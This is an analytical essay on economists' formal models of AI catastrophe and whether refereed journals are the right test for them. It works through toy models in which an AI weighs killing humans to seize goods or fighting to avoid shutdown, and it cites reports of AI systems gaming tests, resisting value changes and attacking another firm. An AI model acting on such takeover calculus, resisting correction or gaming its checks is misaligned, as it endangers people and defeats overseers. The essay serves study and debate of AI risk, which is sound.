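In the exchange model posted on LessWrong in answer to Cowen, the AI makes the decision rather than a planner, and it can choose to kill the other traders and take their goods. The model's author admits that the power to kill is an assumption, but putting a few numbers into the model can show what the AI's decision depends on.

Suppose there are two goods, and the AI and humanity each value what they have at the square root of the product of the two quantities, so both prefer a balance. The AI starts with 3 units of the first good and 1 of the second, and humanity starts with the reverse. If they trade one unit for one unit, each ends up with 2 units of each good, worth √(2 × 2) = 2. If the AI seizes everything instead, it has 4 units of each good, worth 4.

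Suppose the seizure succeeds with probability *q* and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. The AI's expected payoff from attacking is 4*q*, so it attacks when *q* is above 50%. But a war might destroy much of what it wants. If 60% of the humans' goods are lost, victory leaves the AI with 3.4 units of one good and 2.2 of the other, worth about 2.73, and it attacks only if *q* exceeds 73%. If all of the humans' goods are lost, the AI has only its original goods, worth 1.73, and it prefers to trade even when it is sure to win.

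| Human goods lost in the seizure | What a failed AI keeps | The AI attacks if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 50% |
| 60% | Nothing | 73% |
| All | Nothing | It never attacks |
| None | Its own goods | 12% |

The last row shows that deterrence matters as much as strength. If the worst that can happen to an AI after a failed attempt is that people stop trading with it, a small chance of success is enough to make the attempt worthwhile. In the contract example, too, an AI with little to lose was hard to keep honest.

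The author ended by turning Cowen's request around, asking people who think the risk is minimal to show their own models. The author also tried to make some of the disagreement practical, arguing that if safe goals are easy to give an AI, as some sceptics believe, then requiring companies to show that their AI's goals are safe would be little burden. The author replied to sceptics who expect rival AIs to keep one another in check that AIs which all wanted to kill people would probably find a way to cooperate and divide the spoils.

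### Whether people would be worth keeping

The exchange model leaves out production, but an AI might gain by keeping productive people alive. The usual argument for this relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can make 100 chips or 20 loaves in an hour, and a person can make 1 chip or 2 loaves. To make two loaves, the AI gives up 10 chips and the person gives up only 1. Both gain if the AI trades the person 5 chips for two loaves.

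The principle shows that the AI does better by trading with people than by ignoring them, but not that trading is better than replacing them. If the land and energy that keep the person alive could run a second AI, the first AI could either buy 2 loaves from the person or use those resources to make 20.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes the sceptics' case more carefully. He grants that the AI is misaligned, greedy and extremely powerful, and asks when it would still hold back. If people can flee to a rival AI, competition limits how badly each AI can treat them. If a single AI rules everyone, it has what he calls an “encompassing interest” in their output, much as a secure dictator has a reason not to ruin his country. Even if the AI has no long-term stake, people can withhold what they have yet to produce, so it may do better to trade on credit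 than to steal.

In the second case, suppose people produce 100 a year if the AI takes nothing, and their output falls in proportion to the share it takes. If it takes half, they produce 50, and the AI and the people get 25 each. At a discount rate of 5%, an income of 25 a year forever is worth 500 to the AI, so it will not kill people to seize possessions worth 200. At a discount rate of 20%, that income is worth only 125, so it will kill them for those possessions.

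Thompson's model directly answers the counter-demand by stating the assumptions under which a dangerous AI leaves people alive. It requires human output to be worth more to the AI than anything else the AI could do with the same resources. Thompson also finds that human welfare gets worse from each case to the next.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, doubts that this will last, although he worries more about human rulers than about AI. Rulers have always needed other people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. He describes an unlikely but possible future in which AI and robots fill all these roles, the elite lose their reason to support schools or democracy, and it becomes more efficient to replace people even where they have a comparative advantage. He offers no formal model, but he also doesn't assume an AI with strange goals, which is the assumption sceptics find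 hardest to accept.

### Models that derive what the AI does

In a few recent models, the danger depends partly on what people and AIs expect of each other. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), people either trust an AI or strike first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI's incentive to fight is zero or more, no peaceful equilibrium exists, because people who understand the incentive will strike first.

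For example, suppose an AI gets 10 if it cooperates and people leave it running, nothing if it cooperates and they shut it down, and 4 on average if it fights. It cooperates as long as it thinks the chance of a shutdown is below 60%. Expectations of peace and of war can then both be self-fulfilling, as with Schelling's householder and burglar. But if fighting is worth 12, the AI fights even if it is certain that people would leave it running. The theorem covers this second case, where the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption.

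Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (an organisation of central banks), derives more in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In his model, firms give computing power to AI agents, which can use it for productive work or divert it to something their owners don't want, such as scoring well on a test without solving the underlying problem. The agents' objective depends on both the firm's profit and the score. Diverting computing power also raises the chance of losing part of the whole economy's output.

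When agents divert more computing power, useful AI work becomes scarce, workers' wages fall, and each remaining hour of useful work earns the firm more. This gives agents a reason to return to useful work. A higher chance of a common loss has the opposite effect, because it makes profit less attractive while the score keeps its value.

Suppose an hour of useful work is worth 10 to an agent and an hour of diversion is worth 9. If nobody diverts and there is no risk, everybody works. Now suppose that when everybody diverts, there is a 30% chance of losing all profit, and scarcity raises the value of useful work from 10 to 11. Useful work is then worth 7.7 on average, less than the 9 from diversion, so everybody goes on diverting. If scarcity had raised the value of useful work to 13 instead, it would have been worth 9.1 on average, and agents would have returned to work. The same economy can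 therefore settle at low or high diversion, depending on what agents expect and how strongly prices respond.

Pinter also finds that firms may install too much AI, because each ignores the risk it imposes on the others. Two other results are less obvious. When every firm checks more, wages can rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly offsets the benefit of checking. In a version with two industries, expanding AI in one can reduce diversion overall.

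This is close to what Cowen asked Hendrycks for, with prices, wages and agents who respond to them. But it still assumes the unwanted aim and the link from diversion to a shared loss, and that loss is of output, not human life. It also depends heavily on the agents caring about profit, because prices would not influence agents that valued only the score.

Pinter chose his numbers by asking leading AI models for plausible values. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion, though their more pessimistic scenarios imply much larger losses. He presents this as an exploratory exercise, and it is hard to treat it as more when the question is how far AI can be trusted.

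Other economists have tried to derive the AI's goals. Pinter cites Ely and Szentes (2025), who model AI as self-propagating software under natural selection, and Chassang (2026), who studies whether concern for human welfare survives in populations of interacting agents. In both papers, selection acts on those goals, a part of Hendrycks's argument that Cowen had found only in prose.

### Evidence from tests and incidents

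Each model needs at least one number that economics can't supply:

| Model | The missing number | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How often a careless team causes a disaster | Accidents during development and testing |
| Jones | The chance that AI kills everyone | Nothing direct, only expert opinion |
| Growiec and Prettner | The chance that an AI resists correction | Tests of how AI systems react to retraining |
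| The exchange model | The chance that a seizure succeeds | Measurements of what AI systems can do |
| Pinter | How much an AI values its score | Cases of AI systems gaming their tests |

Researchers have learned most about unwanted aims. Pinter cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) and others on AI systems that do well on a test without doing what the test was for. He also cites Betley and colleagues (2025), on bad behaviour that spreads beyond the task on which a model was trained, and Wyse and colleagues (2025), who found that small changes of wording affect how often this behaviour appears. If wording matters that much, an AI's unwanted aim is not the fixed quantity that most of these models assume. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment on resistance to correction, in which Anthropic's model Claude resisted a change to its values.

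Pinter cites a 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of how one firm's AI agents can impose costs on other firms. In his model, such costs are part of the reason firms may install too much AI.

Such incidents are poor evidence about the chance of getting caught, because we know only about the ones somebody noticed. If we know of ten, there may have been ten in all, or twenty of which half went undetected.

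Gaming a test also doesn't show what an AI would do if it could take over a country. These observations make it harder to deny that AI systems will act against their owners' wishes, but they don't provide an estimate of *q* for a seizure of power, the number the exchange model's result depends on.

### Economists who changed their estimates

In early 2026, Noah Smith, an economist with a widely read blog, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation at about 10%. A few months earlier, he had put the chance of extinction alone at 0.1%. He thought he would have given collapse about 1% at that time, so the increase was roughly tenfold. He explained the change to Shapira in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates.

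Seeing what AI agents could do, rather than any formal model, convinced him that he had been thinking about the wrong danger. He still considered it very unlikely that a superintelligent AI would choose to kill people, because it would have little reason to. He now worried that someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe could use an obedient AI to do it, most likely with an engineered virus.

The figure of 10% has a weak basis. Smith questioned several AI models, whose estimates began at about 1.5%, and raised further considerations until the estimates reached 10%. He also looked at a 2023 study where forecasters' answers clustered around zero and around 10%, and decided it was wiser to act as if the 10% group were right.

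He told Shapira that incidents in which AI agents disobey lower his estimate, an unusual reading that comes from his new view. He reads them this way because an AI that doesn't always follow orders might refuse a destructive one, and because small failures warn society before a large one happens. Someone who fears the AI's own aims would take the same incidents as bad news. Cowen's complaint about verbal arguments has some force here, because without a model that includes both dangers it is hard to say whether such incidents should raise or lower an estimate.

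Smith also reported, from a conversation with Chad Jones, that Jones used to expect the great benefits and dangers of AI to arrive together but now expects the dangers first. Smith did not say why Jones had changed his mind. The account is second-hand, but it matters for Jones's second model, in which the gamble and the faster growth come at the same time. With γ at 2, people in that model should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year. If the growth starts twenty years after the gamble, the limit falls to about 2.3% under the same equations.

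## Whether refereed journals were the right test

Several of the economists who have modelled AI catastrophe since 2023 put their work online before a journal had accepted it. Chad Jones released *The A.I. Dilemma* as a working paper in 2023, and the American Economic Association published it in one of its journals a year later. Refereeing may have improved the paper, but it already contained a formal model when he released it. A paper can also pass refereeing without containing any mathematics. Cowen had asked for both a formal model and refereeing, which raises the question of what the refereeing would have added.

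### The papers that existed in April 2023

In his reply on Marginal Revolution, Ngo named one peer-reviewed case for AI risk, a 2022 article in *AI Magazine* by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to an AI as its reward. The AI can't tell from its data whether it should raise the number on the box or the number in front of the camera. It could find out by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it up to the camera. If that earned it a reward of 1, a very capable AI would have reason to take control of the camera and stop people from interfering. The argument has explicit assumptions, but most of it is in prose.

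Ngo's own paper was still under review at the time. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) later published the paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), more than a year and a half after they first posted it online. They called it a position paper, meaning one that argues for a view.

Ngo was counting papers that make the case for the risk, but refereed formal work on related questions already existed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published their model of a race between AI developers in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. A year later, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI. Engineers use this kind of diagram to trace how failures combine into an accident. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a proof at a leading machine-learning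 conference that, in many simple decision problems, most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open, for example by not letting anyone switch it off.

| | Refereed by April 2023 | Not refereed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | The race model, the fault tree, Turner's theorem | Yudkowsky's equation for self-improving AI |
| Mostly verbal | Cohen, Hutter and Osborne | Ngo, Chan and Mindermann; Hendrycks |

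None of the three refereed formal papers met Cowen's April request, because none tried to show that the risk is high. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that carelessness is deadly, Barrett and Baum offered their diagram as a foundation for later estimates, and Turner's theorem concerns idealised agents that always choose the best action. But these papers make it harder to defend Cowen's claim on EconTalk that nobody had done a single model.

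### What referees can check

An economics journal usually sends a paper to a few specialists, who advise the editor on whether the result is new, whether it follows from the assumptions, whether the assumptions suit the question, and whether the result matters. The last is largely a matter of taste. Three journals rejected Akerlof's paper on used cars before a fourth published it. Two rejected it as trivial, and the third's referees thought it was wrong, partly because economics would be very different if it were right. Anyone could check the algebra in a few minutes, so the referees' doubts were mostly about whether the result was interesting or believable.

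Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which accept or reject papers within a few months. Reviewers judge whether a paper is original, technically sound, clear and significant. They normally expect a proof or an experiment to support its claims, and a paper about systems that don't exist yet may have neither.

Baum's later work is a good example of what a refereed journal can publish on this subject. Baum (2024), *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, in *Risk Analysis*, lists six abilities that AI systems might need to take over the world, such as hacking, planning against intelligent opponents and manipulating people, and a seventh characteristic, having dangerous goals. His formula multiplies a probability of takeover that depends on the six abilities by a probability that depends on the goals.

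If those probabilities were 10% and 30%, the risk would be 3%. A referee can ask whether the list leaves out an ability, or whether an AI's goals affect which abilities it acquires, but can't say whether the first probability should be 10% or 1%, because no AI has ever taken over. Baum calls the model "lightly structured" and says it is not precise enough to quantify the risk fully. He also thinks there may be limits to how well anyone can model an unprecedented technological catastrophe.

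Baum concluded that language models at the time fell well short of what a takeover would require. A referee could compare this with published tests, although he warns that AI researchers often publish without refereeing, so even a refereed article may depend on unrefereed ones. Such a conclusion also goes out of date quickly. Hacking was on his list, and two years later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He could still have been right about the systems of 2024, but we can learn little about the systems of 2026 from a referee's approval in 2024.

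### How often two committees agree

Referees also disagree about ordinary papers. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured this disagreement by having two independent committees review the same papers, about a tenth of its submissions. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence re-examined the first experiment, which they ran as conference chairs in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes the second.

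| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected if committees chose at random | about 36% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that would change if the process were rerun | about half | about half |

The two committees agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance. In 2014, the first committee accepted 43 papers and rejected 123, and the second accepted 22 from each group. On those figures, a paper accepted by one committee has a 51% chance of being accepted by another, and a paper rejected by one has an 18% chance. A committee's decision is therefore useful information, but it falls far short of establishing whether a paper is right.

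Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to individual opinion. They split each score into the quality that all of a paper's reviewers recognised, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After they removed the effect of strictness, about half of the remaining variation came from shared quality and half from personal opinion. Seven years later, the scores of accepted papers had no significant correlation with their citation counts, which measure influence rather than truth. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the process was good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones.

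They also warned against wanting too much agreement. Two committees that simply accepted the papers with the most references would always agree, but they would choose badly. Some disagreement can protect an unusual kind of paper, because at least one committee may like it.

Suppose a paper on AI risk has a 30% chance of acceptance at each conference and the decisions are independent. The chance that at least one of five conferences accepts it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Bad luck therefore can't explain a lack of refereed papers for long if people keep submitting them. A shared reluctance to publish speculation could explain it, and so could authors rarely submitting, which fits Ngo's admission about his own field.

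### What Cowen thought authors would gain

Cowen wanted a refereed paper for reasons that did not depend on referees being right. He wrote on Marginal Revolution that publication would make the idea more credible to scientists, and to him. He also thought even a lesser journal would give authors feedback “of a very different kind than from on-line forums”.

He was probably right about the feedback. People who comment on a forum choose what to read, and on LessWrong many of them already share the writer's assumptions. A referee may think the whole subject is foolish, but the author still has to answer the referee's objections to have much chance of publication.

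Cowen's suggestion that rejected authors post their papers with the referee reports is the best part of his request. Readers could then judge the objections for themselves, so it would matter much less whether the journal had been unfair. ICLR already does something like this by posting reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Economics journals normally keep their reports private, so Cowen was asking for more openness than is usual in his own profession.

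### The dispute over "Publish or Perish"

People worried about AI were already arguing about this among themselves. Three weeks before Cowen's request, Krueger (2023), in *Publish or Perish*, told alignment researchers outside universities to write up their work properly and submit it to machine-learning conferences. Krueger ran a research group at Cambridge and himself wanted to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, so it was hard to dismiss him as a hostile outsider.

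His post is a short, stylised account of several conversations. The researchers first told him that they could already talk to everyone they wanted to reach. He replied that strangers might have valuable expertise, and that machine-learning researchers were becoming interested in safety. They then said they didn't know how to write academic papers, and finally that nobody had the time or motivation. He concluded that their funding should depend on producing work that academics can read and judge, which he called "legible". He also argued, admittedly cynically, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to come and talk to them and nobody more skilled criticises their work or makes it obsolete.

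Many commenters objected that academic publishing would hinder research. One thought that getting results into a conference could cut the amount of research some people did by half or more, and could push them towards less useful projects. Academics already chase fashionable topics and split one result into several papers to lengthen their publication lists, and this commenter saw no reason for funders to encourage more of it. Another, who had moved from neuroscience to writing on LessWrong, called the wait for referees an "insane slowdown". A third supported Krueger but conceded that academics often write to impress a reviewer instead of saying plainly what they achieved. On protection from competition, somebody pointed out that anyone can read a forum post for free, while many journals charge.

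Baum deliberately left details out of his article because he thought a detailed account of how AI could take over might help someone build a system that does. The thread did not dwell on this risk. Such omissions give referees less to check.

Krueger's supporters replied that forum posts fail to reach the people who matter. One had shown posts to machine-learning researchers. Some of the researchers assumed there was a good reason they had never heard of the author. Others couldn't judge the work because it had too little connection to code and mathematics, and one reaction was that it couldn't even be called wrong. Another commenter, who wrote for both journals and forums, said that writing for referees forced them to think more clearly. They added that referees would quickly demolish much of what passes for progress on forums because it repeats existing research or is incomplete.

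Several people recommended preprint servers, where researchers post papers without waiting for referees. Posting there avoids most of the delay but brings less feedback. Commenters disagreed about how readily the servers' moderators would accept work from the forums.

Hanson's career came up as evidence on both sides. A commenter quoted his view that amateurs lose their early lead over academics because they come to rely on easier methods and on agreement within a small group of enthusiasts. The commenter also relayed the question of whether Hanson's hundred or so academic publications would eventually matter more than his roughly 3,000 blog posts. Someone replied that the posts obviously would matter more, and that nobody was even mentioning his formal model of how advanced AI would affect economic growth, although it had become quite relevant. If that is right, one economist's formal model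 had little influence on the debate.

The objection about time is a good one when a researcher is trying to solve a technical problem and the people likely to use the work all read the same forum. It is much weaker against the paper Cowen wanted, because that paper was meant to persuade outsiders, and people who won't write for outsiders have little reason to complain about failing to convince them.

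### Economists don't wait for journals either

Economists often read and cite one another's work long before a journal accepts it. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) circulates working papers without refereeing them, and newspapers and governments use the results. Within a few days of Cowen's request, Marginal Revolution quoted a new NBER working paper that found no evidence that patients come to harm when nurse practitioners work without a doctor's oversight.

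One reason is that economics journals are slow. Glenn Ellison of MIT documented in 2002 that the leading ones took well under a year to accept a paper around 1970 but had since come to take about two years in many cases, largely because they demanded more revisions. Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt released their epidemic model in March 2020, when it could still influence policy. The journal version came out in 2021, after vaccination had begun.

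Cowen could reply that economists usually write working papers for journals, with referees in mind, and that colleagues criticize the papers in seminars before they are published. That is a fair description, but it means that the criticism matters more than the journal's acceptance. By that standard, the worriers could have satisfied him with a working paper that hostile specialists had read closely.

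In 2021 Open Philanthropy, the foundation Carlsmith worked for, asked reviewers, including several academic philosophers, to assess his report, and he put their comments online. This is nearly what Cowen suggested for rejected papers, although a foundation that chooses reviewers for its own employee's report is less independent than a journal editor. The reviewers said which premises they doubted and gave their own probabilities. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2070 ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%.
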